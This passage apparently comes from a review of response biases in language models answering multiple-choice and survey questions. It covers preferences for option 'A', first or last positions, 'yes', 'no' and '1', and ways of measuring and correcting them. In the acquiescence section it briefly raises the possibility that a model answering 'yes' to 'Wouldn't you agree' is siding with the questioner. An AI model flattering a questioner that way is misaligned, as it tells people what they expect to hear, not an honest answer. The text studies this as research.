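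With the options in the usual order, the entropy of a model's answers depended much more on its size than on the question. Small models tended to put most of the probability on one answer, and larger ones spread it more evenly, whether the question was about sex or childbirth. This suggested that the models were responding to something other than the questions' content.

### How to measure A-bias

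The researchers then repeated each question with its options in different orders, keeping the letters alphabetical. They used every possible order for most questions, and a sample of orders for long lists and for OpenAI's models. Each option appeared equally often beside each letter, so a model that followed only the content would choose every letter equally often on average. A-bias is the departure from this:

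A-bias = average probability of "A" − 1/k

A model's A-bias is the proportion of the time it chooses "A" minus the proportion expected if it chose at random. If a model chooses "A" 80% of the time on a two-option question, its A-bias is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. A model that always chose "A" would score 0.50 on that question but 0.75 on one with four options, so scores are only comparable between questions with the same number of options.

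On a two-option question, A-bias is half the response pull of a flip pair. Suppose a model chooses "A" 90% of the time when "A" means male and 70% of the time when it means female. The average is 80%, so the A-bias is 0.30. The model chooses "male" 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, which gives a response pull of 0.60 and a stance of 0.20.

All the models had substantial A-bias. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could appear to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population depending on which sex was listed first.

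### Telling the letter from the place

The first option was always labelled "A" in these tests, so the models might have been favouring the first position, as people did with the printed card of children's qualities. In a further experiment on five families of models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied letter and position independently, so that a question could list "B. Female" above "A. Male". The models still favoured "A", usually more strongly than they favoured the first option, especially if they were small.

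"A" is also a common word at the start of English sentences, which could explain why models favour it as a label. To test this, the researchers replaced the label "B" with "I", an even more common opening word. Small models then favoured "I" over "A". When the labels were letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, label preference became somewhat less common, but position preference increased substantially.

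Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem with factual questions in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They repeated a general-knowledge test, each time putting all the correct answers under a single letter. A 30-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the answer was always C, so not every model favours A.

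They then separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position in two ways. First, they shuffled the letters, so that "B" could label any option on the list. Second, they removed the letters and had the model choose between the options' full texts. For five of their 20 models, the table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy across the four possible positions of the correct answer, with and without letters.

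| Model | With letters | Without letters |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 13B | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama 30B | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Removing the letters reduced the unevenness by an average of 6.4 points across the 20 models, which suggests that the letters caused much of it. The unevenness rose slightly in the two Llama 2 models, perhaps because their letter and position preferences had partly cancelled out. Shuffling the letters barely changed the unevenness for GPT-3.5 Turbo (5.1), as we would expect if it was choosing by letter regardless of position.

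However, removing the letters also changed how the researchers read the answers. They had to compare the probabilities of whole phrases, or have GPT-3.5 Turbo write out its choice, and this may account for some of the improvement. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated the shuffling test and found that its effect varied too much between models to rule out position preference. The evidence for label preference is good, but how much it matters compared with position depends on the model. (Researchers can also estimate a model's label preference from its log probabilities and subtract it.)

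### Why averaged answers can seem to represent a group

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each base model's answers over the different orders of the options, the result was close to an even split on every question, whatever the model's size. A model that ignored the content of the options would also produce this result, so it is no evidence of what the models have learned about Americans. If a model chooses "A" 80% of the time regardless of what "A" means, "male" gets 80% in one order and 20% in the other, an average of 50%. Averaged the same way, its answers would also imply that half of people had given birth in the past year.

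This creates a problem for studies that ask which group's answers are closest to a model's. Suppose a model splits 50–50 on every question, one group of people splits 55–45, and another splits 90–10. Researchers often measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence is about 0.005 for the first group and 0.51 for the second, so the model seems to represent the first group a hundred times better. The scores would be the same if both groups held the opposite opinions.

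Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, in the census data and in two large collections of opinion polls, models appeared closest to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched Americans who were moderate, on lower incomes, or Protestant or Catholic, and that models reflected the views of widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In those polls, the groups that base models matched best had the most evenly spread answers for their category (politics, income or religion), while widowed people and those over 65 had the least evenly spread answers for theirs. The spread of answers can therefore explain these results without assuming that the training data contained more text by moderates than by widows.

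The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, so the content of the questions had some influence on them. But the answers generally moved away from an even split without moving closer to the census. Instruction tuning clearly brought answers nearer to those of real Americans only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

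All these results depend on reading the probability of a single letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that instruction-tuned models' written answers change less than their first-token probabilities when the options are reordered. The comparison by Ahnert and colleagues supports this for medium-sized and large models, but not for the smallest. In models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, agreement across option orders and labels was 0.34 for first-token probabilities and 0.18 when the models had to write a valid option. Small models' strong bias towards A is therefore unlikely to come only from how researchers read their answers.

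### Changing order, labels and wording together

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested how these preferences interact. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied the order of the sets, the order of the labels and the type of label (letters or symbols). They also varied whether the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set, and whether GPT-4 had to explain its choice. This gave 32 versions of the question for each of 180 trios of sets.

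Every set appeared equally often in each position and with each label, so a model without these preferences would have chosen the first option half the time and the label "B" over "C" half the time.

| Version of the question | First option chosen | "B" chosen over "C" |
|---|---:|---:|
| All versions | 63.2% | 74.3% |
| Which is closer? | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| Which is farther? | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| No explanation | 67.9% | 78.8% |
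| With explanation | 58.3% | 69.5% |

GPT-4's preference for "B" probably owes little to the letter's closeness in the alphabet to "A", the label of the reference set. If closeness drove the choice, GPT-4 should have preferred "C" when asked which set was farther away, but it still chose "B" 69% of the time. If closeness helps "B" in one wording as much as it hurts it in the other, averaging the two wordings cancels its effect. The average for "B" is still 74%, so closeness would account for only about 5.5 points in either direction.

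When Brucks and Toubia used symbols instead of letters, label preference almost disappeared, but GPT-4 chose the first option 73% of the time, up from 54%. The census study had found the same trade-off with R, S and N. *ABCD* (2026) recommends giving every option an identical label and having the model write out its answer. That prevents a preference for one label over another, but researchers would still need to vary the order of the options.

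The preferences were strongest when they favoured the same option. With "B" listed first and the question asking which set was closer, GPT-4 chose "B" 92% of the time. At worst, with symbols as labels, Llama 3.1 chose the first option 99% of the time. Telling the models that the order and labels were random made almost no difference to GPT-4 but led Llama 3.1 to favour the second option instead.

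Taking the majority answer across all 32 versions removed the bias. Each model then chose each set 50% of the time, as it should with sets drawn at random. Random answers would also give 50%, so Brucks and Toubia ran a separate test with single words and compared the answers with an independent but rough measure of similarity in meaning. The majority answers were more accurate as well as less biased.

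### Newer models and simulated surveys

Option position affects recent models much less on questions with correct answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer in each position from A to D, as Zheng and colleagues had done. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no gap. But GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, even when prompted to think step by step. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options on questions from the US law school admission test had no significant effect on the accuracy of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

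These results may not apply to surveys, because a model that can identify the correct answer is unlikely to choose an option by its letter or position. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba tested four models with every order of the options and could detect position bias only where their accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models answered nearly every question correctly regardless of the order of the options.

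*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight leading models what a government should do in various nuclear crises and negotiations. The questions had no correct answers, and the options were reordered on every run. With five options, the models chose each place between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the expected 20%. The largest imbalance was on two-option questions about arms control, where Llama 4 Maverick chose the second option 65% of the time. That is an A-bias of −0.15, opposite in direction to that of the older models, although each letter again stayed with its place, so the effects of letter and place can't be separated.

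Option order can still matter a great deal when a model plays a survey respondent. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes a small check that reversed the order of the options but kept each option's number. For one of three models, the simulated difference in loneliness between age groups went from 0.5 to −1.7, which reversed the conclusion about which group was lonelier. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the scale changed a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1. In the Dutch web survey of people, the difference was 0.016 on the same range, though the questions were different.

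Many researchers who simulate surveys now routinely shuffle or reverse the options, but this does not make the simulated respondents realistic. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, gave six models demographic profiles and had them answer 100 questions from the World Values Survey, shuffling any options without a natural order. They measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. For the people the simulation matched worst, this distance was 20–28% greater than the equivalent distance between real people. Drawing each answer at random according to the percentage of people who chose it, without a language model, gave a smaller excess of 16%.

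Simulated answers were too evenly spread across the options in the census study, but *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites research in which they varied less than real people's. A model that gives nearly the same answer for everyone it imitates can pass a test for A-bias perfectly, because shuffling the options spreads that answer equally over all the letters.

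## Opinion-poll questions reworded for language models

The census study showed that many models favour "A", but not whether they react to changes in wording as people do. Testing this requires pairs of questions whose effect on people is already known. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues ran one of the first direct tests in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024). They took opinion questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a regular survey of American adults, and paired each with an altered version.

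Of the 2,578 pairs, 176 tested acquiescence, 271 tested response order, 40 tested the difference between "allow" and "forbid", and 252 tested the effect of a "don't know" or middle option. The remaining 1,839 changed only the spelling.

Nine models answered each version 50 times by choosing a letter. Three were Llama 2 base models, and three were the chat versions of the same models, which Meta had trained with human feedback to give answers that people prefer. The other three were Solar, an instruction-tuned model related to the largest Llama 2, and two versions of GPT-3.5.

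The smallest base model needed an average of about 7,000 attempts to produce 50 valid answer letters, so its results describe a very small part of its output. GPT-4 often replied that it was a language model or that the question was subjective, and Tjuatja and colleagues left it out.

### How they measured the shifts

To test for acquiescence, Tjuatja and colleagues chose questions with two options and reworded each one to invite agreement with the first. One original question asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The altered version began "Wouldn't you agree", asked only whether the country was more united, and offered "A. Yes" and "B. No". The shift is the percentage of answers that were A in the altered version minus the percentage in the original. If a model answered "more united" 30% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time,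 the shift would be +10 points.

To test for response-order effects, Tjuatja and colleagues reversed the list of options. Their published formula for the shift is puzzling because a model that always chose the first option would score zero. The formula subtracts the count for the first option in the original list from the count for the first option in the reversed list, which was originally last. The results make more sense if the formula was meant to follow a single option as it moved from last place to first. A positive shift would then mean that the option was chosen more often when it came first, which is what Tjuatja and colleagues expected, as in written surveys of people.

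The study used typos as a control, since a model's answers might change whenever the text changes. People who can still read a misspelled question should give the same opinion. One version replaced random letters, so that "years" became "yeans". Another swapped two letters inside each longer word, and a third scrambled all the letters of those words except the first and last. If typos change a model's answers as much as adding "Wouldn't you agree" does, the effect of that wording may come from general sensitivity to the text rather than acquiescence.

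### What the nine models did

The table gives the average shift in percentage points. Brackets mark shifts that were not statistically significant. The "scrambled" columns show how much answers to the same original questions shifted when only the spelling changed.

| Model | Invited to agree | Scrambled | Order reversed | Scrambled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.9 | −4.5 | 24.9 | (−0.3) |
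| Llama 2 13B | −11.9 | −5.8 | 45.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.3 | (−3.1) | 5.1 | (3.2) |
| Llama 2 7B chat | (1.1) | −12.0 | −9.8 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | (1.9) | −11.5 | −9.3 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 11.1 | (−5.3) | (−0.5) | 15.0 |
| Solar | 18.5 | (2.6) | −9.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | −28.7 | (−2.7) | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 6.5 | −11.8 | −11.1 | 11.9 |

(Solar's order shift is −9.7 in the preprint but 9.7 in the journal version, which has probably lost a minus sign.)

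Six of the nine models agreed significantly more when the question invited agreement, and one agreed significantly less. The average shift was 4.7 points. Krosnick reported an average difference of 14 points for people between agreement questions and forced-choice questions. Only Solar shifted more than that, although the questions put to people were different and usually less leading.

The three base models favoured the first option, as people do in written surveys. Of the other models, four significantly favoured the last option and two showed no significant preference. In the census study, by contrast, instruction-tuned models favoured "A" about as strongly as base models did, so the direction of the preference may depend on the questions or on the particular models.

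No model matched the human pattern on all five kinds of change. Llama 2 70B came closest, moving in the expected direction on four, but it moved 42 points in the wrong direction on "allow" and "forbid". Tjuatja and colleagues write that typos affected this model on three of the five kinds of question, but their detailed results show a significant effect on only one, so its reaction to typos was more human than they suggest.

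Training on human feedback generally made the models less sensitive to rewording. The chat models' answers shifted less than those of their base versions in five of the six comparisons in the table. Swapping "allow" and "forbid" shifted the base models' answers by 42 to 60 points and the chat models' by 4 to 7. But the chat models were more sensitive to typos. In the 27 comparisons where typos mattered, the chat version shifted more in 21, and its shifts were 68% larger on average.

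The typo results also make some of the apparent acquiescence harder to interpret. Inviting agreement made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose A 5.5 points more often, while scrambling letters made it choose A 28.7 points less often. A model this sensitive to spelling could easily move by five points for reasons unrelated to agreement. Typos aren't entirely neutral, since they moved eight of the nine models away from the first option on the two-option questions, perhaps because position or label matters differently when the text is hard to read.

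### Certainty about a letter

In earlier research, people with firm opinions were less affected by the form of a question. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models, treating a model as certain if its 50 answers were mostly the same. They found no consistent relationship between certainty and the size of the shifts.

In Llama 2 13B, reversing the options had the largest effect on the questions where the model seemed most certain. The correlation between uncertainty and the size of the shift was −0.66. We would expect this if the model's apparent certainty came from a strong preference for a letter or position rather than a firm opinion.

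### The trouble with "Wouldn't you agree?"

The question "Wouldn't you agree that the country is more united?" makes clear which answer the questioner expects. A model that answers "yes" may be siding with the questioner, which is closer to sycophancy than to acquiescence. The negative wording is also ambiguous, as Braun noted about "Don't you agree…?"

Besides changing the invitation to agree, the new question leaves out "more divided", which the original offered as an answer. Some of the shift may come from this change in the alternatives, as with the question about men's suitability for politics.

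Tjuatja and colleagues also asked models to agree only with the first of the original options, so they could not calculate a response pull. Suppose a model chooses "more united" 30% of the time in the original question and says "yes" 40% of the time in the altered one. This could be yes-saying, but the new wording might have made the model less decisive. Asking "Wouldn't you agree that the country is more divided?" would help distinguish these explanations. If the model said "yes" 80% of the time, having originally chosen "more divided" 70% of the time, it would be leaning towards "yes" in both versions. If it said "yes" 60% of the time, its answers would have moved closer to an even split in both.

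"Yes" was also always the first option, labelled A. The first option was labelled A in the original question too, so a constant preference for that letter or position would cancel out. But the typo results suggest that such preferences may change with the text. A better test would use both wordings, in both orders, and avoid the negative "wouldn't".

### A preference for the last option

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran a larger test of option order in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They gave nine instruction-tuned models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and altered them in ten ways. The alterations included typos, synonyms, paraphrases, reversed answer scales and an added statement that the question was important.

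Each of the study's more than 167,000 simulated interviews was a single answer to one question. Every model answered only 62 questions, each in 12 versions and 25 times per version, which makes 18,600 answers per model.

All nine models favoured the last option, although Rupprecht and colleagues had expected them to favour the first. When the researchers reversed the list, the models chose the original first option more often in its new place at the end. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold and was largest in Llama 3.1 8B. These increases are relative, so they do not show how many answers changed. Llama 3.1 8B must have chosen the option less than 5% of the time when it came first, since no option can be chosen more than 100% of the time.

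This design separates position from label better than the Pew experiment does. In a question about the importance of family, "very important" kept the number 1 whether it was at the top or the bottom. It was chosen more often at the bottom, which a simple preference for the number 1 can't explain.

The reversal also moved "don't know" from last place to first. Rupprecht and colleagues counted "don't know" and unusable replies together as non-answers. After the reversal, non-answers fell from 40% to 8% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 19% to 2% in Llama 3.1 8B. Most other models changed much less, but non-answers rose from 15% to 28% in the smallest Llama model.

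On questions about elections, Qwen gave no usable opinion 91% of the time when "don't know" was the last option, 34% of the time when it was the first, and never when it was left out. Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers may have restricted what it says about elections, but some of this apparent caution may be a preference for the last option.

Rupprecht and colleagues called a model fully robust on a question if its 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after the question was altered. Llama 3.3 70B met this standard on 52% to 76% of questions with typos, compared with 0% to 11% for the smallest Llama model. But the smallest model's answers varied even when the text was identical, so it would often fail even if typos had no effect. A model that gives the same answer all 25 times can pass much more easily.

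### Is this how people answer?

Rupprecht and colleagues compare the models to people in spoken surveys, who also tend to favour late options. But the models receive the options as text, and people who read the options tend to favour early ones. The resemblance to listeners does not show a shared cause, because a model receives the whole question at once and has no pause after the last option.

Most of the questions used rating scales, so research on scales is a closer comparison than research on lists of unrelated options. People's answers tend to shift towards whichever end of a scale comes first, even in telephone interviews. The models' answers shifted towards the end that came last, so people's results on printed or spoken questionnaires would not predict theirs.

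When Rupprecht and colleagues added a middle option, the larger models did shift their answers towards the centre of the scale, as people often do. Removing "don't know" did not consistently produce this shift, although some smaller models showed a weak tendency towards it.

### The same questions in eight languages

Both studies used English questions, but a preference for an option might depend on the language. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, tested this with human translations of questions from the European Values Study in eight languages, including Czech, French, Norwegian and Russian. They gave 32 open models ten questions, then gave the seven most consistent models 14 more questions. Each question had five options, from strong agreement to strong disagreement or from great concern to none.

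For each question, they tried all 120 orders of the options, both letters and numbers as labels, and three prompt endings. Across eight languages, this produced 5,760 versions of each question. For each version, they recorded the option with the highest log probability, so random sampling could not affect the results.

The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, gave its most common answer to a question 59% of the time on average. Counting strong and mild versions of the same opinion as one answer raised this to 77%. Only seven models gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time, compared with about 20% for choosing at random.

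Labat and colleagues then used mutual information to measure how much each change affected the answers. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing, such as the language, reduces uncertainty about another, such as the model's answer. They grouped the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, so the uncertainty about an answer can't exceed 1.58 bits.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had an average uncertainty of 0.84 bits. Knowing the order of the options reduced it by 0.21 bits, knowing the language by 0.19, and knowing whether the labels were letters or numbers by only 0.01. The model might still prefer certain labels, because if it favoured "A" and "1" equally, switching between letters and numbers would make no difference.

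Order mattered far more, and language far less, in the base version of the same model. On the ten questions that both versions answered, order accounted for 0.93 of the base model's 1.47 bits of uncertainty and language for 0.015. In the instruction-tuned version, order accounted for 0.20 of 0.87 bits and language for 0.24.

Labat and colleagues concluded that language was more informative than order in all seven consistent models. This conclusion depends on an adjustment made because there were 120 orders but only eight languages. Before the adjustment, the average effect was 0.25 bits for language and 0.24 for order, and order had the larger effect in four of the seven models. Some adjustment is reasonable, because a variable with many values can appear informative by chance, but the results don't show that order is a minor problem.

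The effects also depended on the question. In all eight languages, all seven models most often disagreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. But when asked whether work should always come first, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct most often agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three. Its uncertainty on that question was 1.56 bits, close to the maximum. Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harmful answers may have given them firmer positions on discrimination than on work.

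The study did not report which positions the models favoured, so it cannot confirm the preference for last options. It does show that option order affects models' answers outside English, and that an average across questions can hide the fact that some answers are stable and others almost arbitrary.

### Models as stand-ins for respondents

Interest in replacing survey respondents with language models grew after a 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real Americans, a method called *silicon sampling*. According to the review *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), GPT-3 reproduced both the distribution of people's answers and the correlations between them, but models do especially badly at imitating people in non-Western and non-English settings.

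A model's answers can match people's without changing as theirs do when a question is reworded. Tjuatja and colleagues compared each model's answers to the original questions with those of Pew's respondents, and the two GPT-3.5 models matched the respondents almost equally well. But changing "allow" to "forbid" shifted one model's answers by 25 points and the other's by 9, and only the first shift was statistically significant.

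This matters most to researchers who want to use models to test a questionnaire before giving it to people. If the models favour the last option, the test may show a bias that readers of a printed form would not have, and fail to show those readers' bias towards the first option. Shuffling the options would not help, because it can't make the models predict how people would react to a particular order.

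The models in the Pew and World Values Survey experiments were not assigned a person to imitate, so the results do not directly test silicon sampling. However, the small model that showed large order effects in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* was imitating people from particular groups. The order effects did not differ systematically between two ways of making it imitate them, which suggests that the effects came from the underlying model.

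People did not answer the altered questions in either experiment. The researchers took the expected direction of each effect from earlier studies, so they could not tell whether a model's answers shifted by as much as people's would, or on the same questions. An average can also hide shifts in opposite directions. If half the questions shift by +20 points and half by −20, the average is zero. A direct test would be to randomly assign people to the original or altered questions, give both versions to the models, and compare the shifts question by question.

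## Questions with known answers: leanings towards "No" and "1" in open models

A response habit is hard to detect in answers to opinion questions, because nobody knows what the model would have answered without it. Factual questions avoid this problem. If the correct answer is "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, a respondent who knows every answer will say yes half the time, and one who tosses a coin will do the same on average. Someone who says yes to 65% of a long list is therefore leaning towards "yes". Fritz's true-false test of 1927 worked in the same way.

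Psychologists who study young children measure this lean with a simple formula, which also works for models:

bias = (yes answers − no answers) / questions

Suppose a model is right on 90% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and 60% of those whose answer is "no". It says yes to 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 65% overall if the groups are the same size. Its bias is the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers, 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Subtracting its accuracy on the "no" questions from its accuracy on the "yes" questions gives the same result (0.90 − 0.60). This bias is the same measure as the response pull of a flip pair, with correct answers in place of support for a policy.

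A model that knows nearly all the answers can show only a small preference on this measure. If it gets 95% right, its bias can't exceed 0.10 in either direction, even if it says "no" whenever it is unsure. Like a single flip pair, the measure also can't distinguish a preference for the word "no" from a preference for the verdict it expresses.

### Sixteen models, two sets of questions

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open models, which anyone can download and run, so researchers can see the log probability of every token. The models came from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), and half were instruction-tuned versions of the other half.

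One set had 2,100 questions about properties, such as whether an iguana or a trolley basks in the sun. The other had 2,056 questions about short situations. One said that Chao was making Yan's job easier and asked whether Chao was helping Yan. Replacing "helping" with "hindering" changed the correct answer to "no". The models answered each question on its own, and again after a one-line instruction and two examples, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no".

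Models from the same family leaned the same way when given the same set of questions and the same prompt, but the direction often changed with the set or the prompt. Without examples, all four families leaned towards "yes" on the property questions, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned towards "no" on the situations. On the property questions, MPT's slight lean towards "yes" became a lean towards "no" when the instruction and examples were added.

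The instruction-tuned models were less biased on average. On the property questions, the difference was about 0.15 with either prompt. On the situations, it was 0.04 without examples and 0.17 with them.

### Did people learn to say yes from language?

Bhatt and Ivanova used these results to test two explanations of human yes-saying. People may say yes because of social pressure, or because they have heard "yes" more often than "no" and it has become their default answer. Language models learn from text, so if word frequency were enough to cause yes-saying, the models should lean towards "yes" too. Since the models didn't consistently lean that way, Bhatt and Ivanova concluded that the human habit is mainly social.

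The results count against explaining the models' behaviour by word frequency alone. A word's frequency in the training text is fixed, so it can't by itself make the same model lean towards "yes" on one set of questions and "no" on another. Bhatt and Ivanova also tried to correct the bias by subtracting each word's log probability at the start of a text, before any question. If a general preference for one word had caused the bias, this should have roughly removed it. With examples in the prompt, it removed just over half of the average bias on the property questions. On the situations, it reversed the bias and made it slightly larger.

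But how common a word is does affect some of the answers models give. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 equally common categories, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the categories, how often GPT-3 chose a name correlated with how common the name was on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67.

The inference from models to people is even weaker. Bhatt and Ivanova did not count how often "yes" and "no" appear in the models' training text, so they could not show that frequency predicts a lean towards "yes" even in models. Children also learn from speech addressed to them, where the balance of the two words may be quite different.

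Research on children suggests a third explanation. *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (Fritzley and Lee, 2003) found that two-year-olds consistently leaned towards "yes". Four- and five-year-olds showed no lean on questions they could understand, but leaned towards "no" on incomprehensible ones.

In *Three- and 4-year-old children's response tendencies to various interviewers*, Okanda, Kanda and colleagues (2013) asked 115 Japanese children about objects such as an apple and a shoehorn. The questioner was an adult in the room, an adult on video or a robot on video. Four-year-olds leaned towards "yes" only with the adult in the room, which is consistent with social pressure. Three-year-olds leaned towards "yes" even with the robot, and their average bias was 0.35. Okanda and colleagues attribute the younger children's bias to impulse, because young children find it hard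 to hold back a dominant response.

That leaves open why "yes" is the dominant response, and hearing it often could be the reason. A robot may also exert some social pressure. A later project, *Children's yes bias and preferences toward others* (Okanda, 2023), found no difference between children's answers to people and to a robot. The models therefore show that learning from text does not always produce a lean towards "yes", but they do not show that human yes-saying is social.

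### A lean towards "No"

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 newer open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, half of them again instruction-tuned. They added questions on arithmetic and reading comprehension, bringing the total to about 6,600 yes-no questions in four sets. With examples in the prompt, all the models leaned moderately towards "No". Larger and instruction-tuned models usually divided their answers more evenly.

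The examples probably did not cause this lean. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 tends to repeat the answers in its examples, especially the last one. But in all four sets of yes-no questions, the first example was answered "No" and the second "Yes", so repeating the last answer would have produced a lean towards "Yes".

Other recent models lean in different directions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on what follows from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might", with reasoning turned off where possible. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". The Qwen3 family was also split, with three models leaning each way and biases from +0.84 to −0.57.

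The bias was −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini, but some of this may come from the answer key. In one item, the model is told that Savir might be at a party and asked whether it is false that he will probably be there. The correct answer is listed as "yes", because "might" does not imply "probably". But "might" does not rule out "probably" either, so a careful reasoner could say no. On questions without a negation, Opus 4.7 was right 89% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 87% when it was "no", a bias of only 0.02. GPT-5.4-mini still had a bias of −0.22 on those questions.

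### A lean towards "1"

Bhatt and Ivanova found a stronger lean on 12,000 questions with three possible answers. Each question had a premise and a hypothesis. The models had to decide whether the premise made the hypothesis true (entailment), made it false (contradiction) or left it undecided (neutral), and reply with 0, 1 or 2. Each verdict was correct for a third of the questions, but the models generally strongly preferred "1". The base version of Llama 3.1 8B never answered "2".

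The design can't show that the models favor the digit 1 itself. The paper's description of the method lists the meanings of 0, 1 and 2 as neutral, entailment and contradiction, but the prompt printed in its appendix defines 0 as entailment, 1 as neutral and 2 as contradiction. If the models received that prompt, "1" meant that the premise did not give enough information, so they may have been choosing the cautious verdict rather than the digit.

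"1" was also the middle label, and models might favour the middle of a list or scale. The two examples were answered 0 and 2, so the preference for "1" can't come from repeating an earlier answer. Models might, however, tend towards the label missing from the examples.

A preference for the digit is still plausible. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that small digits are especially common in a large collection of training text, and that six open models produced them too often in numerical tasks whose correct digits were evenly distributed. But the answers in those tasks were numbers, whereas 0, 1 and 2 here were only labels for verdicts.

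Researchers could separate these explanations with a crossed design, assigning the digits to the verdicts in all six possible ways, varying the order in which the prompt lists them and including an example of each. Bhatt and Ivanova do not report reassigning the labels. (Huang does swap the labels 1 and 2, in an experiment on moral questions.)

### Subtracting the preference

When a model leans towards one label, its log probabilities may still contain useful information about the correct answer. Bhatt and Ivanova recover it in three steps:

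1. Take about 100 questions with equal numbers of each correct answer, and average the log probability of each label over them.
2. For each new question, subtract these averages from the labels' log probabilities.
3. Choose the label with the highest result.

Suppose that over the 100 questions, "Yes" has an average log probability of −1.6 and "No" has −0.6. The model is then asked whether an iguana basks in the sun. It gives "Yes" −1.0 and "No" −0.8, so its uncorrected answer is "No". The correction gives:

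Yes: −1.0 − (−1.6) = 0.6

No: −0.8 − (−0.6) = −0.2

The corrected answer is "Yes". "No" usually leads by 1.0, so a lead of only 0.2 suggests that the model gives "Yes" an unusually high probability for this question. If the values for the trolley question are −2.5 for "Yes" and −0.3 for "No", the corrected values are −0.9 and 0.3, and the answer remains "No".

The method resembles centring in personality research and, for the same reason, needs a balanced set of questions. If most of the correct answers were "no", subtracting the averages would remove some of the model's knowledge along with its preference.

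The largest improvement came on the reading questions, where the base version of Llama 3.1 8B got 59.0% right and gave one of the two answers 91% of the time. It was therefore right on essentially every question where its more frequent answer was correct, and on only 18% of the others. After the correction, its accuracy rose to 87.9% and its answers were almost evenly divided. The model could already separate most of the true statements from the false ones, but its threshold for giving one of the answers was much too high.

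### Asking about nothing, or averaging over everything

Zhao and colleagues proposed an earlier correction that does not need questions with known answers. They replaced the text to be judged with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and recorded the model's preference. In one test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, whereas a neutral model would give 50%. They divided the probabilities for real reviews by those for the meaningless text. A review rated 55% positive would score 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for negative, so the answer would change to negative. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

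But a meaningless input can still influence the answer. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Batch Calibration* that if "N/A" replaces both sentences in an entailment question, the two match, and the model may reasonably answer that one follows from the other. On a task that matched questions with sentences, this correction reduced the accuracy of one of Google's PaLM 2 models from 81% to 57%.

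Zhou and colleagues instead average the model's scores over a batch of the real questions, without knowing the answers, and subtract that average. On 13 tasks, the same model's average accuracy was 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with Zhao and colleagues' method and 74.4% with the batch method. However, the batch method treats any overall lean as an error, so if most of the correct answers in a batch are "no", it will push the model too far towards "yes".

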